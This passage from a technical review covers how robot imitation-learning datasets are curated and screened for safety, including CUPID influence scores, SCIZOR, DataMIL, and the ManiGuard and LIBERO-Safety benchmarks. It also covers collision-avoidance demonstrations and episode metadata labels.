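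*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) treats the subject more theoretically. One of its theorems gives a bound on compounding error that gets tighter the more closely the policy matches the expert at each step. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) use this theorem in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. On this view, good data are data a policy can match closely, which favors predictable operators.

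### How CUPID scores a demonstration

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define a good demonstration by its effect on what the trained robot achieves. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run it on the task and give each rollout a return, which is +1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Estimate how the policy's average return would change if each demonstration had slightly more weight in training.
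4. Rank the demonstrations by this estimate. Then either remove the lowest from the training set (filtering) or add the highest from a new batch (selection), and train again.

The third step is the difficult one. Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would answer the question directly, but at great expense. CUPID instead uses an influence function, a formula that predicts the effect of a small change in the training data without any retraining. For a demonstration $\xi$, its influence on the return is

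$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where

$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a rollout of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $R(\tau)$ is its return, and $T$ is the number of steps, which is treated as the same for every episode. The rollout contains the situation and action $(s',a')$, the demonstration contains $(s,a)$, and $\ell$ is the training loss on the demonstrated step. The Hessian $G$ is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves as the parameters $\theta$ change, which determines how far the parameters would move if one step were given more weight.

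The quantity $\psi$ is positive if giving the demonstrated step more weight would make the robot's action in the rollout more likely. Suppose the robot swings its arm wide in one rollout, knocks over a bottle and fails. A demonstration that made the wide swing more likely has a positive $\psi$ for that action, but the rollout's return of −1 makes this count against the demonstration. A demonstration that made the actions in a successful rollout more likely gets credit for them.

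The formula doesn't require a model of the physical world, even though the return depends on physics. Agia and colleagues use a standard result from reinforcement learning: the gradient of the average return equals the average, over rollouts, of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. This gradient has no terms for the physics because changing the policy's parameters doesn't change how bottles fall.

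Diffusion policies don't provide an exact log-probability, so CUPID substitutes a simpler quantity computed from the network's output. It also compresses the whole network's gradients to 4,000 numbers. Even with these approximations, scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### What CUPID removed and what it gained

The simulated tests used three robomimic tasks with 300 demonstrations each. On the hardest, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations beat the published result for a policy ten times its size. Those demonstrations were selected with a variant of the method that gives equal weight to CUPID's score and a measure of how erratic a demonstration's influence is. On the simplest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On the third, placing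 a nut on a rod, removing almost any demonstrations, even those from inexperienced operators, made the policy worse.

The real-robot tests had 120 to 160 demonstrations per task and used 25 rollouts for scoring. In the first test, the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight around a cleat. The demonstrations ranged from steady, error-free ones to uneven ones with retries and recoveries. CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection.

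The second task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one third first picked it up and repositioned it. For the test, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing the bin's appearance. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, so this policy too had kept only one of its demonstrated solutions. After curation with CUPID, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

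The exact formula would have worked poorly here, because if all rollouts have the same return, their contributions cancel out on average and leave only noise. CUPID probably succeeded because it used a substitute for the log-probability whose contributions don't cancel this way. With that substitute, demonstrations that resemble the failures get lower scores.

In the third task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a simple horizontal pull. The policy learned to associate white with pulling horizontally, so it often dropped the upper book and succeeded in only 44% of runs. CUPID raised this to 84%, with half the demonstrations removed in the filtering test. A rival method, which learned to recognize situations typical of failed runs, identified the stacked book as the cause of failure instead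 of the misleading background.

Agia and colleagues found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. In the bin task, for example, sliding was smoother and took one movement, while the pick-and-place demonstrations varied more. The mutual-information score and CUPID's own combined score were both low for the pick-and-place demonstrations because of this variation, so the policies trained on the selected demonstrations kept sliding. Human judgement wasn't reliable either. On two of the three simulated tasks, removing the demonstrations with the worst quality labels first lowered the success rate.

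Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on the demonstrations they had chosen using much smaller policies. It did better on both the rope and bin tasks than when they fine-tuned it on the uncurated set. A developer might therefore be able to use a small policy to choose data for a much larger one.

### Other signals of quality

CUPID needs rollouts, and several other methods try to avoid them. Hejna and colleagues score demonstrations by mutual information, a measure of how much the situation $S$ reveals about the action $A$:

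$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the actions in the whole dataset, and $H(A \mid S)$ is the unpredictability that remains once the situation is known. The score is high when operators act in many different ways overall but act similarly in any given situation. Software compresses the images and actions, estimates each step's contribution from how close it lies to other steps, and averages the contributions over the demonstration.

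On robomimic's can-moving task, filtering with this score improved success by over 10% compared with training on all the demonstrations. On a real-world task, putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on all the data did slightly better than the one trained on the best-scoring half, even though half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, such as dropping an object or moving jerkily. The larger set may have helped by providing more images to learn from, but with 15 trials per policy, the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a developer who cares only about success should keep the clumsy demonstrations, while one who worries about dropped objects might leave them out.

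Predictability can also be a poor measure of care when the operator sees something the robot's cameras can't. Hejna and colleagues point out that her actions then look unpredictable, and they see reducing the effect of such hidden factors as an advantage of their score. But an operator who slows down for a colleague outside the picture will look erratic too, so the filter may remove the episodes in which she was being careful. It can also favor long pauses, since doing nothing is easy to predict, and Hejna and colleagues recommend filtering out pauses first.

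*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones. A network is trained to estimate the time between two images from an episode. If it estimates half a second for images taken two seconds apart, the robot has made 1.5 seconds less progress than expected, and that stretch gets a poor score. Each step's final score averages its own score with the mean for its episode, so a slow operator's quicker movements also score lower. A second part of SCIZOR removes near-duplicates.

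Deleting 29.6% of the robomimic data with SCIZOR raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points compared with training on all the data. Deleting 15.8% of Open X-Embodiment raised it by 8.1 points, and deleting 7.9% of the data for a set of real-robot tasks raised it by 32.9. The largest gain came on the real-robot data, which consisted of policy rollouts with human corrections and probably contained more obvious mistakes than ordinary demonstrations do.

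Zhang and colleagues then looked at what SCIZOR's progress test had flagged in 200 of the demonstrations. The three most common categories were slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses. A failed grasp is clearly poor data, but the other two categories could include someone steadying a full glass. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes steady progress, and give stirring food and waiting for it to cook as exceptions.

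Whether SCIZOR would delete careful movement depends on how fast the other operators move. If most of them carry a glass at 0.10 metres a second, an operator moving at that pace is on schedule. If nearly all of them carry it at 0.50, a lone operator moving at 0.10 covers 20 centimetres in two seconds, a distance the network would predict takes 0.4 seconds. She would then be about 1.6 seconds behind, and the filter would tend to remove her data.

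*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) learns a "datamodel", which predicts how well a policy would perform if it were trained on a given subset of the data. The datamodel gives each example a score, and its prediction is the sum of the scores in the subset. One way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets and see which examples tend to go with better performance. Another way, which takes less compute, is to calculate how changing each example's weight would affect the outcome of a single training run.

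DataMIL avoids rollouts by measuring how well the policy predicts the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. On one simulated task, Dass and colleagues used DataMIL to pick the best 10% of a large mixed dataset. The resulting policy succeeded seven times as often as one trained on the whole dataset, and only slightly less often than one trained on data selected with actual success rates. Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL beat earlier selection methods by 10%.

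Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also start from a small set of chosen demonstrations. For each step, they calculate the gradient of the log-probability of the demonstrated action, which is the direction in which training on that step would push the policy. They rescale it to length 1 and call it $g$. A training step's score is its best match with any step in the reference set $\mathcal{V}$:

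$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in\mathcal{V}} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

The method averages these scores over each episode and keeps the highest-scoring episodes. Taking the maximum matters because a reference episode covers several movements, and a step that shows how to grasp a can should not score lower for being irrelevant to putting the can down.

In simulation, the researchers mixed 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to move a can and used ten successful episodes as the reference. The policy trained on the selected data succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival selection method. On a real robot picking up a banana, the rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. The method also separated successes from failures more accurately than its rivals among 200 DROID episodes involving pens and pencils, despite the varied rooms and camera angles. These tests mostly check whether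 the method recognizes failed attempts, which is easier to check than whether it can tell careful successes from careless ones.

### The objective decides which data are good

All five methods can help a robot finish its task. They differ in how much say the developer has over what else counts.

| Method | What the developer supplies | How a preference for care could enter |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID | A return for each rollout | A penalty in the return |
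| DataMIL | Held-out demonstrations, or another measure of performance | Careful held-out demonstrations, or a different measure |
| Quality over Quantity | Reference episodes | Careful reference episodes |
| Mutual information | Successful demonstrations | No direct way |
| SCIZOR | Deletion thresholds | No direct way |

The last two methods have built-in standards, predictability and steady progress, which a developer can't easily replace with gentleness. They appear more neutral because nobody has to give them a goal. The other three methods leave the standard open. Dass and colleagues say that success rate is only the most common choice of metric and that their framework allows others.

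In CUPID, the derivation works for any numerical return. A developer who cares about spills and contact force could replace the +1 or −1 with

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \lambda\,N(\tau) - \mu\,\max\left(F(\tau) - F_0,\;0\right)$$

where $S$ is the original success score, $N$ is 1 if something spilled and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the highest contact force in the rollout. $F_0$ is the force the developer considers harmless, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the price of a spill and of each newton above the limit.

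In the earlier glass example, slow carries spill 1% of the time and fast ones 10%. If success means only that the glass reaches the other side of the table, both kinds have a return of 1, which gives CUPID no basis for ranking one above the other. If each spill subtracts 2 points, the average return is 0.98 for slow carries and 0.80 for fast ones, so demonstrations that make slow carrying more likely rise in the ranking.

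The developer could also penalize time, and would then have to decide how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid one spill. Slow carries score higher only if that number is above the roughly 89 seconds calculated earlier. A time limit also sets this tradeoff, but less visibly. If the evaluation stops every run after 8 seconds, all the slow carries count as failures, and CUPID will select the fast ones.

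A force penalty is practical because only the rollouts need a return, so only the test robot needs a force sensor. A developer could put a pressure plate under the shelf, run the policy, and find out which demonstrations encourage hard landings, even though DROID-style recordings contain no direct force measurements. The recordings would still need to differ in a way the policy can learn, such as a faster descent.

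A demonstration's score depends on the test conditions as much as on the return. CUPID could identify sliding the bin as a poor strategy because the researchers had changed the bin before the test. If nobody stands near the robot during the rollouts, how the robot treats bystanders in a demonstration can't affect that demonstration's score.

To use Quality over Quantity, the developer would choose careful episodes as the reference. A simple policy might have a single adjustable number, the speed at which it carries the glass, currently 0.18 metres a second. Training on a slow demonstration pushes this number down, and training on a fast one pushes it up, so the rescaled gradients are −1 and +1. If all the reference episodes are slow, every slow demonstration scores (−1) × (−1) = 1 and every fast one scores −1, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

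If the reference set includes one fast episode, the fast demonstrations also match a reference and score 1, so the method can no longer tell the two kinds apart. A random sample of ten successful carries would include at least one fast one nearly 90% of the time. A real network has millions of parameters and won't behave this neatly, but the example suggests that someone should check every reference episode for care as well as success. Lee and colleagues chose their references at random, and in most of their tests they drew them from successful episodes.

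Neither CUPID nor *Quality over Quantity* tried these changes. CUPID did test other returns, such as giving failures 0 instead of −1, but all of them were based on success. (In the exact formula, this change leaves the ranking the same on average, because adding a constant to every return has no average effect.) The nearest evidence comes from OopsieVerse, which deleted damaging episodes directly, without estimating influence, and obtained safer policies. Screening demonstrations this way avoids the uncertainty of influence scores, but it can remove only the harm that someone detects in the recordings.

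### What selection costs

CUPID used 100 rollouts per task in simulation and 25 on real robots. Its rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on the simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. These numbers are manageable for measuring whether the robot finishes a task, but rare accidents would need many more. A policy that spills 2.8% of the time has about an even chance of no spills in 25 rollouts, and a spill penalty would then not affect the rankings. Force is easier to work with because every rollout produces a reading.

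Learning from bad outcomes also poses a safety problem. The robot has to spill something to show which demonstrations lead to spills, and nobody would let it injure people to find out which ones lead to injuries. Dass and colleagues avoid real-world rollouts partly because they consider them "time-consuming and often dangerous". A simulator, or a glass filled with beads instead of water, could provide some of the evidence more safely.

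Methods that use reference episodes instead of rollouts still give uncertain scores. When Lee and colleagues repeated one selection with three random seeds, the agreement between the rankings was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was higher than for the two rival methods, but some episodes could still be kept in one run and deleted in another. Dass and colleagues scored groups of training examples because they found the estimates for single examples too noisy.

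Selection can also remove variety that the robot needs. Lee and colleagues first selected individual steps, but ended up with too many grasps and too few of the movements that lead up to them. They therefore switched to selecting whole episodes, which meant keeping any bad moments inside a good episode. CUPID and DataMIL have a related weakness, because they add up separate scores for demonstrations or groups of them. Suppose two demonstrations show how to recover when a glass starts to tip. Removing either one does little harm while the other remains, so both may get low scores. If the developer then deletes both, the robot loses the ability to recover.

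CUPID doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove either. The right amount ranged from almost none on the nut-and-rod task to most of the dataset on cube lifting. A developer normally finds it by removing different amounts, training a policy on each remaining set and comparing success rates, so the amount removed is also chosen for task success. If two amounts lead to equally successful policies, the developer could choose between them by measuring contact force or near misses.

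The loss of slow, careful episodes is harder to notice than the other drawbacks, because the success rate may rise when they are removed. These studies mainly report success rates and how well each method identifies poor data, so they don't show whether policies trained on the selected data handled objects more gently or more roughly. A developer could check for this loss by comparing the pace, pauses and landing speeds of the deleted episodes with those of the remaining ones. The developer could also keep the slow episodes with a descriptive label and decide later whether the slowness was a fault.

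## Training on demonstrations screened for safety

A developer can also write down what counts as unsafe and train only on demonstrations that avoid it. The policy never receives the rule and must learn it from the demonstrations. Two simulated benchmarks from 2026 include large datasets of this kind. Motion planners seem to have produced most or all of the demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about screening and imitation than about teleoperators' habits.

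### Rules that software can check

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, built 200 household tasks in six families. The robot takes an object out of crowded tableware (Clutter), puts one in a drawer (Cabinet), takes apart a stack (Stack), caps a container before carrying it (Lid), closes a jar before lifting it (Jar), or wipes a dirty container before pouring food into it (Dusty). Each task has a goal and a separate safety rule, written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time. The rule for Jar is

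$$\big(\text{on}(jar, table)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{closed}(jar)\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{upright}(jar)\wedge\neg\,\text{dropped}(jar)\big)$$

$\mathbf{W}$ means "unless and until", and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". The robot must therefore keep the jar on the table until its lid is closed, and must never tip it over or drop it.

Before a run starts, software turns the rule into a small state machine. In its first state, the jar is open and has to stay on the table. Closing the lid moves the machine to a state that allows lifting. If the jar leaves the table first, the machine enters a "violated" state and stays there. The check runs at every simulation step but never stops the robot, so a run can break the rule and still reach the goal.

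What counts as "safe" here depends on the details of the rules. The jar counts as upright until it tilts more than 30 degrees, and an ordinary cup in Clutter until it tilts more than 45 degrees. A liquid counts as spilled only when more than 15% of it has left the container. An object counts as dropped only when it has fallen nearly to the floor, so a cup that lands hard on the table and stays upright breaks no rule. None of the rules limits speed or contact force.

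Peng and colleagues discarded demonstrations that missed the goal or broke a rule, and released 8,000 that passed, 40 for each task. To produce the demonstrations, people first marked 1,547 suitable grasps on 221 objects by hand. Each family of tasks has a template of movements. In the template for the Cabinet family, the robot moves an obstacle aside, opens the drawer, puts the object in and closes the drawer. A motion planner then fills in the path, with random variation in the grasp, the approach and the height of the lift.

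ManiGuard also lets people teleoperate the simulated robot, and according to one figure caption, the dataset came from both teleoperation and the planner. The paper does not report how much came from each. However, its detailed description of the planner pipeline attributes all 40 demonstrations per task to that pipeline, so teleoperation probably contributed little or nothing.

### Why a robot that does nothing looks safe

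Peng and colleagues tested three VLAs before and after fine-tuning on the screened demonstrations, and a fourth, GR00T N1.6, only afterwards. They fine-tuned each model separately for each family of tasks. The standard instructions don't mention the safety rule, so the policies could learn it during fine-tuning only from the demonstrations.

A run becomes "engaged" when any part of the arm first touches an object that matters to the task. A "safe success" is a run that reaches the goal without breaking a rule. A robot that never moves would break no rules but would have no safe successes. The temporal logic also allows a robot to never move, because $\mathbf{W}$ doesn't require anyone to close the jar.

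The untuned models come fairly close to this extreme. The table covers 600 runs per model, three for each task, in familiar conditions.

| Model | Engaged runs | Runs that broke a rule | Safe share of all runs | Violation rate among engaged runs | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before | 248 | 134 | 77.7% | 54.0% | 2 |
| π0.5, after | 502 | 105 | 82.5% | 20.9% | 179 |
| π0, before | 338 | 100 | 83.3% | 29.6% | 1 |
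| π0, after | 575 | 143 | 76.2% | 24.8% | 162 |
| SmolVLA, before | 198 | 101 | 83.2% | 51.2% | 0 |
| SmolVLA, after | 532 | 224 | 62.7% | 42.1% | 45 |

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 had 466 safe runs, but in 352 of them the arm never touched anything relevant. When it did, it broke a rule 54% of the time. Fine-tuning cut this rate to 21% and doubled the number of runs in which the arm touched something relevant.

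Fine-tuning made SmolVLA somewhat safer in the runs where it engaged, but it engaged so much more often that it broke rules in more than twice as many runs. The overall violation rate is the share of engaged runs multiplied by the violation rate among them. For SmolVLA, this was 0.33 × 0.51, or about 17%, before fine-tuning and 0.89 × 0.42, or about 37%, afterwards. Someone who lives with the robot would probably care more about the overall rate.

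Peng and colleagues report that 6% to 21% of successful runs, depending on the model, broke a rule, even though the models had been fine-tuned only on safe, successful demonstrations. The rate of safe success ranged from 7.5% for SmolVLA to 29.8% for π0.5. Task success rates don't measure rule violations. π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke rules in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

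These averages are also kinder than they should be, because no model broke a rule in any Clutter run, even before fine-tuning. Perhaps the objects there are hard to topple, or the limits are loose. Clutter makes up more than a quarter of the runs and supplies most of the successes. Without it, the paper's counts give a less favourable picture:

| Fine-tuned model | Successes outside Clutter | Of these, broke a rule |
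|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59 | 12 (20%) |
| π0 | 58 | 30 (52%) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| SmolVLA | 13 | 12 (92%) |

Leaving out Clutter also changes how much fine-tuning seems to have helped. Among engaged runs in the other five families, the violation rate fell from 61% to 29% for π0.5 and from 51% to 35% for π0. For SmolVLA it fell only from 61% to 58%, so most of its apparent improvement came from touching more objects in Clutter, the one family with no violations.

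Nearly all of these results come from simulation. The researchers also ran three of the fine-tuned models on a real arm, with 30 runs for each of 12 combinations of model, task family and test condition. Simulated and real results were closely correlated for success rates (0.91) and safe success rates (0.88), but not for violation rates (0.09). Some of the same accidents happened on the real robot, such as GR00T knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but the simulator did not predict how often. The real scenes only approximated the simulated ones, and a person judged the violations by eye.

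### More demonstrations of the same kind

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on Clutter and Cabinet with 8, 20, 32 or 40 screened demonstrations per task. On Clutter, more demonstrations mainly helped the robot finish, and with 40 per task it succeeded safely in 80% of runs. The violation rate could not improve because it was already zero with 8. The researchers trained each policy for two passes through its data, so policies with more demonstrations also trained for longer, which may account for part of the gain.

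On Cabinet, safe success stayed near zero with any number of demonstrations. With 40 per task, the robot never completed the task in 105 runs. It did become less likely to cause an accident, breaking a rule in 14 of 19 engaged runs before fine-tuning and 31 of 104 afterwards.

Peng and colleagues conclude that such tasks may need different demonstrations rather than more of them. The Cabinet result is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. The task has four stages and a time limit of nearly five minutes, compared with under a minute for Clutter. A policy that can't finish the task will have no safe successes, whatever it has learned about safety. A task that the robot usually completes, but often unsafely, would better test whether more screened data helps.

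### LIBERO-Safety and its planner

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in which the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In four groups of tasks, a simulated robot has to grasp objects at safe places, work with a human figure, move around clutter on a table, or avoid a hand that is holding something. A fifth group, about refusing harmful instructions, involves no movement. The main rules forbid contact with certain objects. Some tasks also limit how hard the gripper may press on something delicate, an explicit standard of gentleness that ManiGuard lacks. Breaking any rule ends the run and counts as a failure, so only safe runs count as successes.

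A person specifies only a few key positions for the gripper, such as just before a grasp and at the grasp itself. A planner connects them with a path that keeps the robot and whatever it is holding clear of obstacles. Each key position has five versions for variety, which can combine in 625 ways in a task with four stages. People then check that the motions complete the task and obey the rules. The final dataset has 19,664 demonstrations over 40 tasks.

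Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on this data. On the easiest level of the table-clutter tasks, the success rate was 65.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, 58.0% for π0.5, 13.3% for OpenVLA and 0.7% for π0. The demonstrations were the same for every model and all free of collisions, so the trained robot's behavior must depend heavily on the model and how it was trained.

To test the effect of more data, the researchers trained π0.5 on 50 or 500 demonstrations per task. They tested the policies on the hardest level of the hand-avoidance tasks, with hand positions and held objects that were missing from the training data. They also ran the planner, which had direct access to scene information that the policies had to infer from images.

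| Controller | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| Motion planner | 87.0% | 0.0% |

The improvement is too small to support Cui and colleagues' interpretation that more data improves both success and safety. Success rose by 2.4 percentage points, but the standard deviation across three training seeds was 6.1 points for the larger dataset. If each policy had 150 runs, as the paper's protocol implies, the drop in collisions amounts to four runs. Ten times as much data may help a little or not at all.

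The gap between the policies and the planner is much clearer. The planner never collided in this test, and people had checked the demonstrations it produced for training. A policy trained on 500 of these demonstrations per task still collided in one run out of ten and took about a third longer than the planner. Nearly 39% of its runs failed in other ways. In the failures the researchers examined, robots often stopped, wobbled until time ran out, or took the wrong object.

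The policies had still learned something about obstacles. When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles from a table-clutter scene, π0.5 moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detours from its training data, which suggests that it had connected the detours with the obstacles, at least in that scene. The connection was weaker when the objects were arranged in unfamiliar layouts, which raised the collision rate on the easiest table-clutter tasks from 2.7% to 6.3%.

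### The missing comparison

Neither study includes a policy trained on equally many unscreened demonstrations, so the benefit of screening can't be separated from the benefit of practising the task. The untuned models in ManiGuard had never trained on its tasks. A robot that learns where to put its fingers will probably knock over fewer cups, even if a few of its examples include knocked-over cups. That skill could account for some or all of the fall from 54% to 21%.

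In LIBERO-Safety, the planner had already made the data safe before people screened it. The planner generated 500 candidates for each of 40 tasks, or 20,000 in total, and people removed 336 of them, about 1.7%. If every removed candidate contained a collision, and a policy trained on the full set reproduced them in proportion, its collision rate would have been at most 1.7 points higher than with screening. This isn't a strict limit, because a policy might copy some behaviours more often than they appear in the data.

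Screening the same demonstrations more strictly can't remove the collisions that remain. The fine-tuning data contained no collisions for the policy to copy, so the remaining ones must come from imperfect imitation, situations the data didn't cover, or earlier training.

Screening may help more when teleoperated data contains frequent accidents, as in OopsieVerse, where it led to safer policies. A developer whose operators break a rule in 30% of successful episodes has much more to gain from screening than one whose planner breaks it in 1%.

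To test screening fairly, researchers would train two policies for the same number of steps on successful demonstrations from one pool. The first would learn only from demonstrations that broke no rule, and the second from an equally large random sample of the whole pool. The researchers would then compare violation rates among engaged runs. If screening lowered the rate from 26% to 21%, they would need about 1,100 engaged runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the runs are independent. Peng and colleagues already ran each model 3,000 times, so this is feasible in simulation.

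Such a test should also check which demonstrations pass the screening. If an object is easy to grasp from the left and awkward from the right, more of the attempts from the right will end in accidents, and the screened set will contain mostly grasps from the left. Keeping 40 demonstrations per task, as ManiGuard does, balances the tasks but not the situations within each task. The policy would then be trained on the fewest demonstrations of the situations where accidents are most likely.

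### What safe successes leave out

A set of safe successes mostly shows tasks going well, so it does little to stop small errors from compounding.

A jar that has tilted 25 degrees in the gripper hasn't broken the rule yet, though the next movement could break it. The screen would accept a demonstration in which the robot then steadies the jar. But a planner that is given the position of every object will rarely produce such near-failures, so the dataset probably has few examples. Their shortage therefore comes more from the planner than from the screen.

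The screen deletes recoveries that follow an accident. If an operator knocks over a cup, stands it up again and finishes the task, the robot should copy the recovery but not the accident. Because the "violated" state is permanent, the screen discards the whole episode. The monitor labels every step, so a developer could instead cut out only the moments that led to the accident, as in OopsieVerse. This would require saving the episodes that the pipeline now throws away.

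Demonstrating recoveries could be worth the trouble because it could reduce collisions even if the robot drifts towards obstacles just as often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy drifts to within two centimetres of an obstacle in 20% of its runs and hits it in half of those, so 10% of runs end in a collision. To halve that rate through better imitation alone, the developer would have to halve the drifting. If demonstrations of backing away instead cut the chance of a hit after drifting from 50% to 10%, the collision rate would fall to 2%.

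The most useful recoveries would depend on the policy. In ManiGuard, the weakest models typically broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something, so they presumably need better approaches and first contacts. The fine-tuned π0.5 lasted longer when unstacking objects, and its median first violation came a quarter of the way through the time left after contact. Peng and colleagues suggest using the monitor to find dangerous situations that the data barely cover, then collecting demonstrations there. A planner could start from a tilted jar, or from a gripper already too close to a cup, without risking a real jar or cup.

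The demonstrations can also lack safe alternative routes. Both pipelines vary the grasp and the approach, but a planner tends to produce efficient paths. A policy may need other routes when something blocks the usual one.

### Adding routes around an obstacle

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this last idea with teleoperated demonstrations on a real robot arm. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer closed. In every test run, an obstacle stood in the direct path.

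The researchers compared three datasets of equal size for each task. All of them began with the same 50 ordinary demonstrations. To these they added 150 of one kind:

- direct routes, with obstacles in view but out of the way
- varied routes that curved or swung to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way
- avoidance routes that went over or around an obstacle in the direct path

The policies trained on direct routes collided in every run, for both tasks and both VLAs tested. Yet their demonstrations were free of collisions, and a screen like the one in LIBERO-Safety would have passed them. The operators may well have cared about not hitting the obstacle, but it was never in their way, so the recordings could not show them avoiding it.

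Huang and colleagues then added a safety filter, a program that adjusts the policy's commands while the robot is running. It uses a camera to find the obstacle, and it draws one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand. Let $h$ measure the gap between them. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

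where $\dot{h}$ is how fast the gap is growing, and $\alpha$ is a function that gets smaller as the gap closes. If $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ per second, for instance, a hand 10 centimetres from the obstacle may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second, and at 1 centimetre it may approach at only 2. The filter is an explicit speed limit that depends on distance.

With the filter on, no run ended in a collision, but whether the robot could still complete its task depended on the demonstrations. The table gives the share of 20 runs that succeeded without a collision.

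| Added demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct routes, filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied routes, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance routes, filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter pushes the hand away from the direct path, and a policy trained only on that path often can't finish the task from the new position. The varied and avoidance datasets cover more of the space around the path. The variety of demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. With the dataset size fixed, safe success on the sponge task rose as the researchers increased the number of routes around the obstacle from one to two to three. For π0.5, the varied and avoidance datasets still gave safe success rates of 50% to 60% with 50 added demonstrations instead of 150.

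Some of the avoidance behavior carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

Tests with the filter off showed how much safety the demonstrations had taught by themselves. On the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and 65% after training on avoidance routes. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures dropped to 50% and 35%. Changing the data alone therefore brought a large improvement over colliding every time, though this would still be a poor safety record for a robot near people.

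With 20 runs each, the difference between the varied and avoidance routes could be due to chance. These figures also count every run without a collision, even if the robot never finished. The policy trained on varied routes may also have avoided some obstacles because it had learned to swing wide, without detecting them. A test with the obstacle on the wider route could show whether it was detecting obstacles or just swinging wide.

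Huang and colleagues added demonstrations of alternative ways to succeed, not of recoveries from mistakes. The closest evidence on how operators should respond to trouble comes from HABIT, whose policy learned to move away from people after operators pulled the arm back instead of stopping it. In both studies, the safer behaviour came from operators who had faced the hazard or practised other routes, so deleting unsafe episodes from the original demonstrations could not have produced it.

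The filter also has gaps. In these tests, it protected against contact between the robot's hand and an obstacle the camera had found. It did not cover the elbow, and it did not limit how hard the gripper squeezed or how fast the sponge, or a glass in its place, came down.

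## Labelling demonstrations so that speed and care can be chosen later

Selection and screening both discard demonstrations, so someone has to decide before training which ones are good enough to keep. A developer can instead keep them all, label each episode with how the operator did the task, and specify the desired label when the robot runs.

Labelling leaves the training objective unchanged and adds the labels to the instruction in the context $\mathcal{C}_t$ of the behaviour cloning formula. An ideal imitator given a label reproduces the behaviour in the episodes that had it, so requesting a label has the same effect on the robot's behaviour as training only on episodes with that label.

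In the earlier glass example, 80 of 100 carries take ten seconds and spill 1% of the time, and the other 20 take two seconds and spill 10% of the time. The effect of labelling the carries depends on what the label describes.

| Label and request | Share of fast carries | Expected spills |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 20% | 2.8% |
| Outcome label, request "no spill" | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| Duration label, request "ten seconds" | 0% | 1% |
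| Duration label, request "two seconds" | 100% | 10% |

Labelling demonstrations by outcome helps as little as deleting the spills did, because most fast carries end without a spill. To prevent spills, the developer has to label the behaviour that causes them.

Labelling the 20 fast episodes is more practical than deleting them because real networks learn from limited data. The policy can still learn from these episodes where to grasp the glass and how to find the other side of the table, while the label accounts for the difference in pace.

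### The labels in π0.7

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, uses three such labels, which Ai and colleagues call episode metadata:

- Overall speed is the length of the episode in steps, grouped into bins 500 steps wide. Any episode of 1,750 to 2,250 steps gets the label "2000".
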